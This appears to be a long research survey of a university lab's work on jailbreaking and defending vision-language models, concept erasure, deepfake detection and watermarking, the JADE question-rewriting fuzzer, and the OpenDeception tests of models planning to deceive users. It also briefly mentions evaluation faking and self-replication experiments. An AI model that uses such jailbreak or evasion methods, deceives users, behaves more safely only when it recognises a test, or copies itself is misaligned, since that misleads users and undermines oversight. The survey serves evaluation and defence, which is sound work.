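GPT-4o mini's rate should be high, because the team chose pairs that had already worked against it. Surprisingly, more than a quarter of them failed the second time, presumably because of randomness in the model's answers, a newer version of the model or a different verdict from the judge. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, had also helped write the attacks and was one of the 11 models tested. The large gap between Claude and the others probably doesn't depend on the choice of judge, but a gap of a few points could.

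### BlueSuffix, a defence in three parts

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *BlueSuffix*, proposed a defence that changes only the input, so a developer can use it with a model whose internal numbers are private. Ma and Jiang were on the team. The defence works as follows:

- An image purifier adds random noise to the picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network that turns noisy pictures into clean ones. An attack that depends on exact pixel values mostly disappears, while the visible objects remain.
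- A text purifier, either GPT-4o or a small Llama model, rewrites the request in more detail without changing its meaning. This tends to make a disguised harmful request easier to recognise.
- A small language model based on GPT-2 adds a suffix to the rewritten request, usually some kind of hint or reminder.

The team trained the suffix generator π with PPO to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(y) - \beta\, D_{KL}\left(\pi \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)\right]$$

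R is 1 if a judge considers the target's answer y harmless and 0 if not. The second term is a KL penalty that keeps the generator close to the original GPT-2, as in RLHF. Training used LLaVA's answers to BAP, an attack that alters both image and text.

The table shows BAP's success rate in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. The middle column shows the rate with two existing defences combined, the image purifier and a fixed instruction to watch for harmful requests.

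| Target | No defence | Image purifier and safety instruction | BlueSuffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 61.0% | 11.8% | 4.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 62.3% | 16.1% | 9.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 58.5% | 19.3% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | about 41% | 2–3% | under 0.5% |

The simple combination removes most of the danger, and BlueSuffix removes at least a good part of the rest. The text purifier alone sometimes made a jailbreak stronger, and adding the suffix to it helped more than adding the image purifier. BlueSuffix cut the success rate to zero on every model against four attacks that alter only the image or only the text. One of these tests had just 40 requests, so the true rate there could be as high as 9%.

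A bigger concern is that GPT-4o both supplied the training rewards and judged the final tests. A generator trained this way could learn to produce answers that GPT-4o wrongly rates as harmless, much as a chatbot can exploit its reward model. The team also scored some answers with a separate toxicity detector, but such detectors target offensive language more than dangerous instructions.

Zhao and colleagues say the suffix generator uses information from both image and text. However, the generator reads only the text, and the image can influence it only during training, through the target's answers. As evidence, they report that the mutual information between input and answer (how much one reveals about the other) rose from 4.37 to 4.47 when they included the suffix. But adding a variable can never lower mutual information, so a slight rise is weak evidence that the suffix draws on the image.

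BlueSuffix modestly reduced how often LLaVA answered harmless prompts properly. With GPT-4o as the judge, LLaVA properly answered 81.6% of 500 such prompts without the defence, 78.0% with it and 74.8% with the safety instruction alone. BlueSuffix also adds computation, since every request has to pass through a diffusion model and two additional language models.

The team also tested the defence against an attacker who knows how it works and reruns BAP on the cleaned inputs. The attack's success rate on LLaVA rose only from 4.7% to 5.6%. An attacker who optimised against all three parts of the defence at once might do better.

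### Erasing a concept from an image generator

The harm from a text-to-image model is in the images it generates, and a developer may want to prevent nude pictures or copies of a living artist's style. Filtering prompts works poorly for a downloadable model because users can remove the filter. Concept erasure instead alters the model so that it no longer generates the unwanted content.

*Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes the vision group's method, RECE. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. The program turns the prompt into lists of numbers called embeddings, and matrices inside the network convert these embeddings into guidance for the picture. RECE edits those matrices so that they convert the embedding of an unwanted concept into the guidance for something harmless. A formula gives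 the edited matrices without further training.

The concept can return because the rest of the network still knows how to draw it. Some other embedding may now produce the guidance that c used to produce, and it needn't be the embedding of any normal word. An attacker can search for a prompt that comes close to it. RECE searches first, by calculating

$$c' = \arg\min_{v}\ \|W'v - Wc\|^2 + \lambda\|v\|^2$$

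with the first term summed over all the edited matrices. The embedding c′ is the one that best brings the old guidance back. RECE erases it as well, calculates the next one and repeats. The λ term keeps c′ small, so that erasing it does less damage to unrelated concepts.

The whole edit takes about three seconds. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) had already set out the same two requirements, that erasure should survive paraphrased or specially learned prompts and that it should leave other concepts alone, but its method trains a small extra module. The RECE team reports more thorough erasure than earlier methods, only minor damage to other images and better resistance to automated attacks. Repeated erasure still covers only the substitutes that the formula finds. It's also most useful to a company that runs the model itself, because a user who has the original weights can ignore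 the edited ones.

### Comparing six models in January 2026

In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (2026), Ma, Wang, Jiang, Jingjing Chen and colleagues compared four chat models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-VL) and two image generators (Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5). They tested the chat models on five standard text benchmarks and four that combine images with text, then applied 30 published jailbreaks to each of 100 harmful typed requests. All figures are percentages, and higher is safer.

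| Model | Standard text tests | Standard image-text tests | Withstood the three most effective jailbreaks | Withstood all 30 jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 92.1 | 37 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1 | 82.5 | 29 | 2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2 | 83.3 | 27 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6 | 68.0 | 35 | 4 |

GPT-5.2 came first throughout. It also led a test of compliance with rules drawn from the EU AI Act and two other frameworks, scoring 90% to Grok's 46%. The order of the others depends on the test. Grok, for example, came last on the standard tests but second on the adversarial tests. Qwen3-VL's text average is low mainly because it scored 45% on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. Without BBQ it would have averaged 89%, one point behind GPT-5.2 and ahead of Gemini.

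Other evaluations partly match Fudan's results. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores for the previous generation of models: 0.98 for GPT-5, 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.84 for Grok-4. This is the same order as in Fudan's standard text tests. However, *aiXamine* (2026) ranks Gemini 3 above Grok 4.1 for resistance to attacks.

The fall from about 90% to 6% is so large partly because a model has to withstand every jailbreak to pass. A model that withstood each of the 30 jailbreaks 90% of the time, independently, would withstand all of them on only about 4% of requests. The 6% figure is therefore relevant to a determined attacker who can try everything, but not to what a typical user will see. Even so, at least one of the three most effective jailbreaks worked against GPT-5.2 on 63% of requests, which is a serious weakness.

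Under the same attack, Grok was safe 97% of the time in English but only 3% in Chinese. On the image-text tests, the models did best when a harmless picture and a harmless sentence were dangerous only together, scoring 87% to 98%. They did worse on memes, scoring 55% to 89%. The two image generators were somewhat better at blocking regulated kinds of content, but ambiguous or adversarial prompts still got past them.

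### Mistaken judges and ageing attacks

Nearly all of the 2026 results depend on automated judges. Ma and colleagues measured the safety of all the jailbreak answers with Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from Alibaba, which also makes Qwen3-VL. The classifier shows no obvious bias towards Qwen3-VL, which came last on this measure. But it labelled 81% of GPT-5.2's answers as refusals and only 54% as safe, so at least a third of the refusals must have counted as unsafe. Ma and colleagues note that a model can refuse and then give harmful content anyway. That surely happens, but a third seems too many. An accidental swap of the refusal and safety columns would also explain the numbers.

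In the same report, the team asked the four chat models to judge whether other models' responses were safe. On a public test in 17 languages, their average F1 scores were 0.70 to 0.79. A judge with precision and recall of 76%, which gives an F1 score of 0.76, would miss about a quarter of the unsafe responses, and about a quarter of the responses it flagged would be safe. On the team's own test, based on regional rules, the scores were only 0.38 to 0.65.

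Mistakes like these add up when a model has to pass all 30 tests. If judges wrongly flagged 5% of harmless answers, a perfectly safe model would pass all 30 on only about 21% of requests. The worst-case scores are therefore probably too low, although judges that miss harmful answers raise them. Judges can also mistake a false answer for a dangerous one. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) deals with models that respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but are deliberately wrong. A judge without expert knowledge would count these as successful jailbreaks. Human judging avoids some of these errors but is expensive for thousands of answers.

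Safety scores do go out of date. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (July 2026), a text safety benchmark, GPT-4o scored 0.56 on English prompts, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00. The 2024 success rates on MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA are therefore very weak evidence about current commercial models. But a perfect score on a standard benchmark doesn't show that a model can withstand jailbreaks, as GPT-5.2's results illustrate.

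The attack methods seem to stay effective longer than the individual prompts. Ma and colleagues found that jailbreaks with fixed wording now mostly fail, while those that adapt to the model's answers over several turns still work consistently. The stored pairs in VLJailbreakBench will therefore become easier for new models to refuse, especially if developers train on them. Running IDEATOR again with a newer model as the attacker would be a better test.

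## Detecting deepfakes and other AI-generated media

By 2020, several deepfake detectors had reported accuracies above 95%, but many of the tests used fakes that researchers had made themselves. Zi, Chang and colleagues (2020) argued in *WildDeepfake* that such fakes are too easy to spot. Researchers typically filmed a few volunteers talking, then swapped their faces using popular software with little fine-tuning, which often left blur or jitter around the face. People who post deepfakes online use more varied software, often take more care, and may show more than ten people in one scene. A detector can therefore do well on laboratory fakes by learning the flaws of a few programs.

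### Fakes from the internet

Four of the five researchers were at Fudan, and Xingjun Ma was still at Deakin. They built their dataset as follows:

- They searched video-sharing sites for titles containing "deepfake" and collected over 1,200 videos.
- They removed videos made with older editing techniques and those whose original they couldn't find, which left 707.
- A program cut out and aligned the faces in each frame.
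- Three trained annotators labelled each sequence of faces as real, fake or unknown, using the title and the original video. The team discarded the unknowns and any sequence on which the annotators disagreed.

The search produced 3,805 real and 3,509 fake sequences, with about 1.18 million face images in total. It is biased because someone who wants to deceive people won't put "deepfake" in the title. The set is more realistic than one made of laboratory fakes, but it probably contains few of the most harmful deepfakes.

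XceptionNet, the best of ten existing networks, was right 99.6% of the time on lightly compressed fakes from FaceForensics++, a popular laboratory dataset, but only 69.3% of the time on WildDeepfake. The other nine scored 59% to 66% on WildDeepfake, where guessing would score about 50%. The team seems to have trained each network separately on each dataset. If so, real-world fakes are hard to recognise even after training on similar examples, and a detector trained only on laboratory fakes would presumably do worse. Pu, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2021) collected 1,869 videos from YouTube and Bilibili for *Deepfake Videos in the Wild*, and also concluded that existing detectors were not ready for real use.

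Zi and colleagues also proposed a detector, ADDNet, based on how face-swapping software blends two faces:

$$O = t \odot (1-A) + g \odot A$$

Here t is the original face, g is the generated one and A is a mask with values from 0 to 1. At the nose, A might be 1, so the output O shows only the generated face. At the edge of the jaw, A might be 0.5, so O mixes the two faces equally.

The detector doesn't have access to the mask the forger used, so it makes its own from 68 points that it locates on the face. It creates one mask for the whole face and another for the eyes, nose and mouth, blurs their edges and adds them together. It then multiplies its internal responses by the combined mask at several layers, which gives more weight to the areas a forger is likely to have changed.

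ADDNet scored 76.3% on WildDeepfake, seven points above XceptionNet. The team doesn't report results for the same network without the mask, so the extra layers may explain some of the gain. A version that examined 50 frames at once scored only 65.5%. Zi and colleagues suggest that forging a video frame by frame disturbs the information in its movement, but this version also received less detailed images, with half the width and height.

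### Comparing parts of a face

Jingjing Chen and Yu-Gang Jiang then worked on a detector that looks for inconsistencies within a face. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *M2TR*, start from the observation that traces of forgery vary in size. A wrong colour at the corner of the mouth covers a few pixels, while a visible seam can run around the whole face. M2TR works like this:

- It takes a cropped face of 320 by 320 pixels and turns it into an 80-by-80 grid of features.
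- One branch cuts the grid into patches of four sizes, from 10 cells wide up to the whole grid, and compares patches of the same size with each other.
- The other branch converts the features into frequencies, which separate fine detail from broad shapes. It learns which frequencies to strengthen or weaken, then converts the result back. This helps because compression can hide a flaw from view while leaving traces of it in the frequencies.
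- The network combines the two branches and repeats the process four times.
- It outputs a probability that the face is fake and a map of the altered area.

On FaceForensics++, M2TR correctly classified 99.5% of uncompressed frames, 97.9% of lightly compressed frames and 92.9% of heavily compressed frames. Without the frequency branch, accuracy on heavily compressed frames fell to 89.3%.

The team also built a dataset, SR-DF, with 1,000 real videos from FaceForensics++ and 4,000 fakes. Two of its four forgery methods swap faces, and the other two make a person's own face copy someone else's expressions. Another program matches the colours of the face and the background. Wang, Wu and colleagues say SR-DF has better visual quality than existing datasets, but it did slightly worse than Celeb-DF, another lab-made dataset, on two of their three quality measures.

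The table shows AUC, the percentage chance that a detector scores a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random real image. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50.

| Detector and training data | FaceForensics++ | Celeb-DF | SR-DF |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2TR, trained on FaceForensics++ | 99.5 | 68.2 | 63.7 |
| XceptionNet, trained on FaceForensics++ | 99.7 | 48.2 | 37.9 |
| M2TR, trained on SR-DF | 79.7 | 82.1 | 91.2 |
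| XceptionNet, trained on SR-DF | 63.2 | 59.4 | 88.2 |

XceptionNet and M2TR look equally good within FaceForensics++ and differ only on the other datasets. XceptionNet did worse than guessing on SR-DF, even though that dataset's real videos come from the same collection it had trained on. M2TR did better, but its AUC of 64% to 68% is still poor, and an earlier detector scored 73.4% on Celeb-DF after the same training. Training M2TR on SR-DF raised its Celeb-DF score to 82.1%, which is good evidence that training on more varied fakes helps a detector generalize.

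### Why most alarms can be false

About half the sequences in WildDeepfake are fake, but on most websites fakes are much rarer. Suppose a site checks a million videos, 1,000 of them fake, with a detector that is right about 98% of the fakes and 98% of the real videos. This is roughly M2TR's accuracy on lightly compressed frames. The detector catches 980 fakes, but it also flags 2% of the 999,000 real videos, or 19,980. The share of its alarms that are correct is

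$$\frac{980}{980 + 19{,}980} \approx 4.7\%$$

On a test set with equal numbers of real and fake videos, 98% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1% for half the alarms on the website to be correct.

Such a detector is still useful if people check the videos it flags, since they would have to watch about 21,000 instead of a million. Using it to remove videos automatically would be a bad idea, because the site would wrongly accuse thousands of users.

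### Images generated from scratch

A face swap changes part of a real picture, while programs such as Midjourney generate the entire image. In *RA-Det*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to detect fully generated images by how they respond to small changes. Most of the team was at Jiangnan University, while Yunhao Chen and Ma were at Fudan.

RA-Det passes an image through a large pre-trained network that describes its content as a list of numbers. It then alters the image slightly and compares the new description with the old one. Descriptions of generated images tend to shift more than those of real photographs. A second network learns which alterations make this difference largest, using the loss

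$$\mathcal{L} = \max\left(0,\ s_{\text{fake}} - s_{\text{real}} + 0.1\right)$$

where s is the average similarity between the two descriptions. If it is 0.95 for real images and 0.90 for fakes, the loss is 0.05, and training continues to widen the gap until it reaches 0.1. The final verdict also uses the original description and fine pixel detail. Replacing the learned alterations with random noise lowered average accuracy from 93.5% to 86.1%.

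The researchers attribute the effect to generators memorising their training images, and prove a lower limit on the gap that is proportional to

$$\Delta - B\sqrt{M/2}$$

M is smaller when a generator memorises more, B is the network's maximum sensitivity to small changes, and Δ is a difference in sensitivity that can't exceed B. The limit is therefore positive only if M is below 2. That would require the generator's output to be distributed almost exactly like slightly noisy copies of its training images, which seems unlikely for most generators. The measured gap doesn't depend on this proof, but the cause of the gap remains uncertain.

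The test images came from PatchCraft, an earlier detection project by Sheng Li, Zhenxing Qian, Xinpeng Zhang and two others. The main result, 93.5%, is an average over 16 mostly older generators, after training on fakes from only one of them, ProGAN. The appendix adds seven newer generators, where the average was 81%. Some of them depended heavily on the training data:

| Accuracy (%) on images from | Trained on ProGAN | Trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
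|---|---|---|
| 16 established generators | 93.5 | 92.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 75.6 | 91.9 |
| Midjourney v6 | 75.0 | 81.2 |
| FLUX | 57.2 | 85.4 |
| VAR | 91.6 | 79.6 |

Wang, Chen and colleagues take the similar averages as evidence that their signal isn't specific to one generator, but the results for FLUX and VAR suggest that it partly depends on the generator.

They also point out a flaw in the training data for DIRE, an earlier detector. The real images were JPEGs and the fakes were PNGs, so DIRE could learn to tell them apart by file format. When others removed this difference, DIRE's accuracy dropped substantially.

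### Detectors that explain themselves

A detector that outputs only "fake, 93%" gives a journalist little to check. A vision-language model can give reasons, but general models tend to miss small flaws. *Identity-Aware Vision-Language Model for Explainable Face Forgery Detection* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines two kinds of evidence. Its model looks for visual flaws, using a small added network that takes fine detail from the early layers of the image encoder. It also checks whether the scene fits the information it has about the person, for example whether the behaviour is plausible. The team, which included Jingjing Chen and Jiang, reports 94.3% accuracy.

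Checking the person's identity could still work when a generator leaves no visible flaws. But it requires knowledge about the person, so it suits politicians better than private citizens, and it could wrongly flag a genuine recording of a politician acting out of character. A model's explanation for its verdict may also be convincing but wrong. *Verus-Insight* (2026), which deals with generated video, notes that common measures of explanation quality don't show whether each claimed flaw is really there. An evaluation should therefore check both the verdict and the location of every flaw the model mentions.

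### Marking images in advance

Fudan's multimedia-security group also works on proactive methods, which hide a signal in an image before anyone edits it. By 2008, Zhang was publishing on fragile watermarks, which break where someone alters the image. The group's later DRAW project aims to protect raw camera data.

*GenPTW* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a watermark for AI-generated pictures that identifies their source and shows where someone has edited them. Zhang and two others were at Fudan, and the rest were at Ant Group. Many image generators produce a compressed version of a picture and then enlarge it in three steps. GenPTW adds a 64-bit message at each step. The first two steps adapt the signal to the picture's content, and the last spreads it over every position, so that an edit anywhere disturbs it. A separate network reads the message and maps the edited areas.

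The team also made a version of its GenPTW watermark for existing photographs. When an AI program replaced part of a photograph, this version's map of the edits had an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.22 for the best passive method. *OmniGuard* (2024), a rival watermark, scored slightly higher at 0.96 and changed the picture less. For generated images, GenPTW scored 0.97.

The message is also hard to destroy by accident. After a program rewrote an entire generated image, GenPTW still recovered 96.9% of the bits, or about 62 of the 64. LaWa, an earlier method, recovered 59%, while guessing would give 50%. However, GenPTW often marks the whole picture as edited in such cases, so the map is of little use.

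A watermark can largely avoid false alarms. If a checker accepts up to six wrong bits, and an unmarked picture produces random bits, the picture will match a particular message about once in 220 billion tries. But a picture without a watermark may still be AI-generated, because not every generator adds one. As with concept erasure, people who run a model themselves can leave out the protection. They might also remove a watermark from a finished picture. *RecoverMark* (2026) cites a paper by Xuandong Zhao and others whose title describes invisible watermarks as "provably removable using generative AI". Gan and colleagues found that the message survived one kind of regeneration, but they didn't test GenPTW against an attacker who knows how it works.

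### New generators, compression and evasion

*Towards Real-World Deepfake Detection* (2025) reached a similar conclusion five years after WildDeepfake, using over 60,000 forged images from nine commercial platforms. It found that existing detectors were of limited practical use in tests that included simulated sharing on social networks. Training on newer fakes helps only partly. In *AIGI-26* (2026), which covers 26 modern generators, a standard network was right only 70.8% of the time even after training on the benchmark's own images. The strongest detector's average precision, a measure of how well it ranks fakes above real images, ranged from 83.5% to 99.9% depending on the generator.

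Compression remains a problem mainly for small detectors that rely on fine pixel patterns. *Generalizable Detection of AI Generated Images with Large Models* (2026) found that these detectors lose noticeable accuracy after blurring, compression or resizing. Large multimodal models lost less, probably because they rely more on what the picture shows, and a combination of both kinds was the most robust. RA-Det did better than three other detectors under blur and compression, but the strongest compression tested, JPEG quality 85, is fairly mild.

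Deliberate evasion is harder to stop. In *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found that tiny adversarial changes easily get generated faces past existing detectors, although adversarial training helped considerably. Wang, Chen and colleagues leave adversarial attacks on RA-Det to future work, which is a notable gap because an attacker could try to make a generated image's description as stable as a photograph's.

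An attacker may be able to evade a detector without studying it. When AI replaces one object in a photograph, it can leave faint traces across the entire image. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) describes a test that restores the background's original fine detail but keeps the generated object. Sightengine, a commercial detector, caught 68% of fakes after JPEG compression but only 12% in this test. A watermark like GenPTW's should work better if the photograph was marked in advance, because the new object lacks the hidden signal whatever happens to the background.

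## Automated safety questions and tests for deception

People who write safety tests for chatbots can't foresee every dangerous question, just as designers of deepfake detectors can't foresee every forgery. Testers can write a few hundred questions by hand, but once developers have trained a model to refuse those, the test is a poor guide to how the model would respond to the same questions worded differently.

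Fudan's System Software and Security Lab approached this problem from software security, where researchers often look for bugs by fuzzing. A fuzzing program feeds an application thousands of altered inputs until one makes it crash. *JADE* (Zhang, Pan and Yang, 2023) applied the idea to language, with a program that rewrites a question until a chatbot gives an unsafe answer.

### How JADE rewrites a question

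JADE's rules are based on the work of the linguist Noam Chomsky, who argued that a limited set of grammatical rules can produce an unlimited number of sentences. The program first parses a seed question, which means working out which words form phrases. In "How can I store apples over the winter?", for example, "store apples over the winter" is a verb phrase that contains the noun phrase "apples".

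The program then applies two kinds of rule, which native speakers wrote for each language. Generative rules expand a phrase, and transformational rules rearrange the sentence. An invented example shows how this might work:

| Step | Question |
|---|---|
| Seed | How can I store apples over the winter? |
| Expand the noun phrase | How can I store the ripe apples from my garden over the winter? |
| Expand the verb phrase | How can I safely store the ripe apples from my garden over the winter? |
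| Move the time to the front and make the verb passive | Over the winter, how can the ripe apples from my garden be safely stored? |

The tested model answers each version, and a second language model judges whether the answer is unsafe. If the answer is safe, JADE makes the question more complex and repeats the test.

Many jailbreaks add gibberish or a long role-playing story to a request, which developers can learn to detect. JADE's questions are ordinary but wordy sentences, so they have no obvious pattern to filter out.

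Keeping the meaning the same is difficult. Even in the apple example, the second version asks about ripe apples from a garden, and the best advice for those might differ from that for apples from a shop. Zhang and colleagues say their rewriting preserves the core meaning of the seed, but some of the rewritten questions in their appendix mean something different. An unsafe answer to one of these doesn't show that complicated grammar hid the original request from the model.

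### The results from 2023

The team tested 18 models in three groups and built a separate set of questions for each group. The open-source Chinese group included Fudan's own MOSS. The table gives the unsafe-answer rates published on the project's page, *JADE*:

| Group | Models | Average | Safest model | Least safe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source Chinese | ChatGLM, ChatGLM2, InternLM, Ziya, Baichuan, BELLE, MOSS, ChatYuan2 | 74.1% | 49.0% | 93.5% |
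| Commercial Chinese | Doubao, Wenxin Yiyan, ChatGLM, SenseChat, Baichuan, ABAB | 77.5% | 56.0% | 90.0% |
| Commercial English | ChatGPT, Claude, PaLM 2, LLaMA 2 | 74.4% | 35.0% | 91.3% |

The seeds produced far fewer unsafe answers, although Zhang and colleagues give their rate as about 20% in one place and 10% in another.

The averages hide large differences between models. In the English group, where the average failure rate was 74%, one model failed on 35% of the questions and another on 91%, so the other two must have averaged about 86%. One model was much safer than the other three, and the average doesn't describe any of them well.

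The rates also depend on how the team chose the questions. JADE keeps rewriting a question until a model fails, so the finished sets contain questions that were likely to make a model fail. Any attack is more likely to succeed by luck when it is repeated, so the rate could rise even if complexity made no difference. Isolating the effect of complexity would require comparing JADE's questions with an equal number of simple rewordings.

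Luck on a single model can't explain all the results, however. In the set for open-source Chinese models, 30% of the questions drew unsafe answers from all eight models. If the models had failed independently at their average rate, at most 9% of the questions would have done so. Either the models shared weaknesses, which is plausible for models trained in similar ways, or the team favoured questions that had already drawn unsafe answers from several of them.

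Zhang and colleagues attribute the results to the unlimited number of possible sentence structures, which training examples can never fully cover. This is true, but a model can learn to recognise dangerous requests without training on every structure, just as it can learn to write new sentences without training on every possible sentence. The 2023 models may have had too little safety training on long or indirect questions. The perfect scores in *AIR-BENCH Live* suggest that more recent models do much better on standard safety questions, so JADE's rates are weak evidence about current models.

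### How far to trust the judge

The team couldn't check every answer by hand, so it improved the judging model with active learning, a method in which a program chooses the most useful examples for people to label. Human experts labelled a small number of answers, and the algorithm used these labels to revise the judge's instructions over several rounds.

Zhang and colleagues report that this brought the judge closer to the experts' opinions, but they give no agreement rate in the text. The missing figure matters more for the seeds than for the rewritten questions. Suppose the judge catches every unsafe answer but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. A true unsafe rate of 70% would then appear as 73%, and a true rate of 10% as 19%. Errors of this size couldn't produce the rise from the seeds to the finished questions, unless the judge was much worse at assessing answers to complicated questions.

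### JADE after 2023

In *JADE-DB*, Zhang, Pan and Yang (2024) turned the project into a benchmark with over a thousand questions on more than 30 topics. Experienced testers and experts from several disciplines wrote the original questions, and the program produced versions of them at three levels of difficulty. The questions cover crime, violations of people's rights, discrimination and "core values".

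Chinese rules require generative AI services to uphold "socialist core values", which include political ones. A model could therefore count as unsafe for a political answer that many people elsewhere would consider acceptable. Outsiders can't easily check how much this affects the results, because the public files leave out politically sensitive questions. According to SourcePulse's *jade-db*, a summary of the code project, the files omit these questions because of regulations, and researchers who want them have to email Mi Zhang.

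Later releases went beyond writing questions. JADE 3.0 covers training models to be safer. JADE 4.0 covers retrieving safety regulations, presumably so that a model can consult the relevant rule before it answers. JADE 5.0 tests text-to-image models. The team behind JADE, Whitzard AI, describes JADE as a platform for "evaluation and governance" and says it releases datasets and models on the sharing site Hugging Face. In August 2026, the team's page there listed none, though some of the question sets were on GitHub.

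### OpenDeception's simulated conversations

JADE evaluates single answers, but scams usually take a conversation. *OpenDeception*, by Wu, Gao and colleagues including Pan and Yang, tested whether language models plan to deceive the person they are talking to. The lab first released it in April 2025.

The researchers wrote 50 scenarios based on real cases of deception. Language models played both sides, because the researchers didn't want to expose people to manipulation and recordings of real conversations of this kind are rare and expensive to collect. The simulation gives the models roles and goals. In an invented example, one model might play a gym's sales assistant trying to sell a year's membership, and the other a student who wants to get fitter but is short of money.

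The tested model writes down its thoughts as well as what it says to the user. If the sales assistant thinks "She's worried about the price, so I'll pretend the discount ends today" and then mentions a deadline, the thought shows that it intends to deceive her. The deadline alone wouldn't show this, because the discount might really end that day.

The team trained two small models to monitor these conversations:

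- IntentNet, with 3 billion parameters, reads the tested model's thoughts and predicts whether it intends to deceive. It was right about 93% of the time on validation data.
- TrustNet estimates how far the user has come to trust the AI. Human annotators often disagreed when they had to give trust a number, so the team trained TrustNet on pairs of user responses instead, much as developers train a reward model. It was right 77% of the time.

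The version presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026 covers 11 ordinary language models and three reasoning models. For most of these models, more than 90% of "goal-driven" conversations showed an intention to deceive. The rate was higher for larger models, and reasoning models were more likely to plan deception and better at carrying it out. Otherwise, more capable models weren't necessarily better at deceiving.

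A lie succeeds in these conversations when one language model convinces another. People might be more or less suspicious than a simulated user, so success in the simulation doesn't show whether the same lie would convince a person.

IntentNet's errors could also inflate the rate. If one flagged turn was enough to count a conversation as deceptive, each additional turn would add another chance of a false alarm, as each jailbreak does when a model has to withstand all 30.

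Wu and colleagues also ran the two monitors on a conversation adapted from a documented case in which an AI had encouraged a user towards suicide. The system gave a warning before the user's estimated trust reached a critical level. This is a promising use, but one case can't show how many such conversations the monitors would miss, or how often they would interrupt harmless ones.

### Is the model deceptive or just obedient?

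A rate above 90% doesn't necessarily show that language models are naturally inclined to deceive, because the models had been given a role and a goal. They may have been playing a part, as an honest actor might play a swindler. The team also found that a model's ability to deceive was strongly correlated with its ability to follow instructions, which is what one would expect if the models were mostly doing as they were told.

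How much a deception test reveals about a model depends partly on how much of the deception is already in the instructions. If the model has to hide its real aim, deceiving the user is part of the task. If it only has to sell a gym membership, it could describe the gym honestly and accept a refusal, so inventing a deadline shows that it will lie when the truth might not work. Even this doesn't show that the model has any aim of its own, since the goal of selling memberships came from the prompt.

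A model's written thoughts don't conclusively show whether it intends to deceive, either. A model playing a dishonest salesman will probably write a dishonest salesman's thoughts. Another model might mislead the user without writing down a plan to do so, which would leave IntentNet little to detect.

Control conditions would help more, such as running the same conversation without the goal, or with the goal and an explicit instruction to be honest. A model that lied in 90% of conversations with the goal and 5% without it would be responding mainly to the goal. If it kept lying after being told to be honest, obedience would be a poor explanation for the lying.

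Some other tests make similar comparisons. *DeceptionBench* has 150 scenarios in five areas, including healthcare and education, and compares neutral conditions with offers of reward and with coercion. *AgentDecept* (2026) gives agents the same user request in matched tasks with and without pressure. It also records whether an agent later corrects a misleading claim, which separates lasting deception from corrected mistakes.

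OpenDeception is therefore better evidence about misuse than about the models' own tendencies. A fraudster can write a role and a hidden goal into a prompt in a minute, and safety training apparently did little to stop most of the tested models from playing the role. Whether the model was deceptive or obedient makes no difference to the victim, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to know whether an ordinary assistant, without such a role, would lie to its user.

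Another paper from the lab, *Evaluation Faking* (2025), found that models that recognise a test may behave more safely in it.

### From the lab to standards and television

The lab also works on the security of agents. Its site, 系统软件与安全实验室, lists *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (2025), a paper on automatically finding "taint-style" vulnerabilities in agents. These flaws let untrusted text, such as a sentence in an email, reach an operation it should never control, such as running a command. The site also offers a collection of running servers that use MCP, a common way to connect models to outside tools.

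Mi Zhang is the lab's clearest link to Chinese regulation. She helped draft the national standard *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* and takes part in TC260, the committee that writes China's information-security standards. In May 2026 she attended its AI working group's meeting on 16 standards, one of which sets basic security requirements for agents.

She has also run projects with Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu, and lectured on JADE to Huawei's application-security laboratory in July 2025. These contacts give developers a quick way to learn about weaknesses in their models. But Baidu makes Wenxin Yiyan, one of the chatbots JADE tested, and the lab publishes a safety ranking of general-purpose models. Readers would benefit if the lab disclosed, with each ranking, any work for the companies in it.

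Zhang gives talks and interviews for the wider public. She spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and has explained topics such as advertisements in AI search answers and coded jailbreak prompts to a research institute of the Southern Metropolis newspaper group. She says coverage of JADE and related work has had more than ten million impressions, which count appearances on a screen rather than readers.

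Yang's team has an agent, also called Whitzard, that reproduces known software vulnerabilities. Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG), which has Yang on its advisory board, reported that CCTV News covered the agent in August 2026 for placing second on CyberGym, a test with 1,507 real vulnerabilities. The agent reproduced 91.2% of them and finished ahead of entries from Microsoft and Anthropic.

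## The self-replication experiments of 2024 and 2025

The lab's most widely reported experiments also gave language models control of a computer, but the task was to copy themselves. Min Yang's group released *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* on 9 December 2024. In it, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) claim that AI systems built on two freely downloadable models made working copies of themselves without human help. In a larger study the group released in March 2025, 11 of 32 models succeeded at least once.

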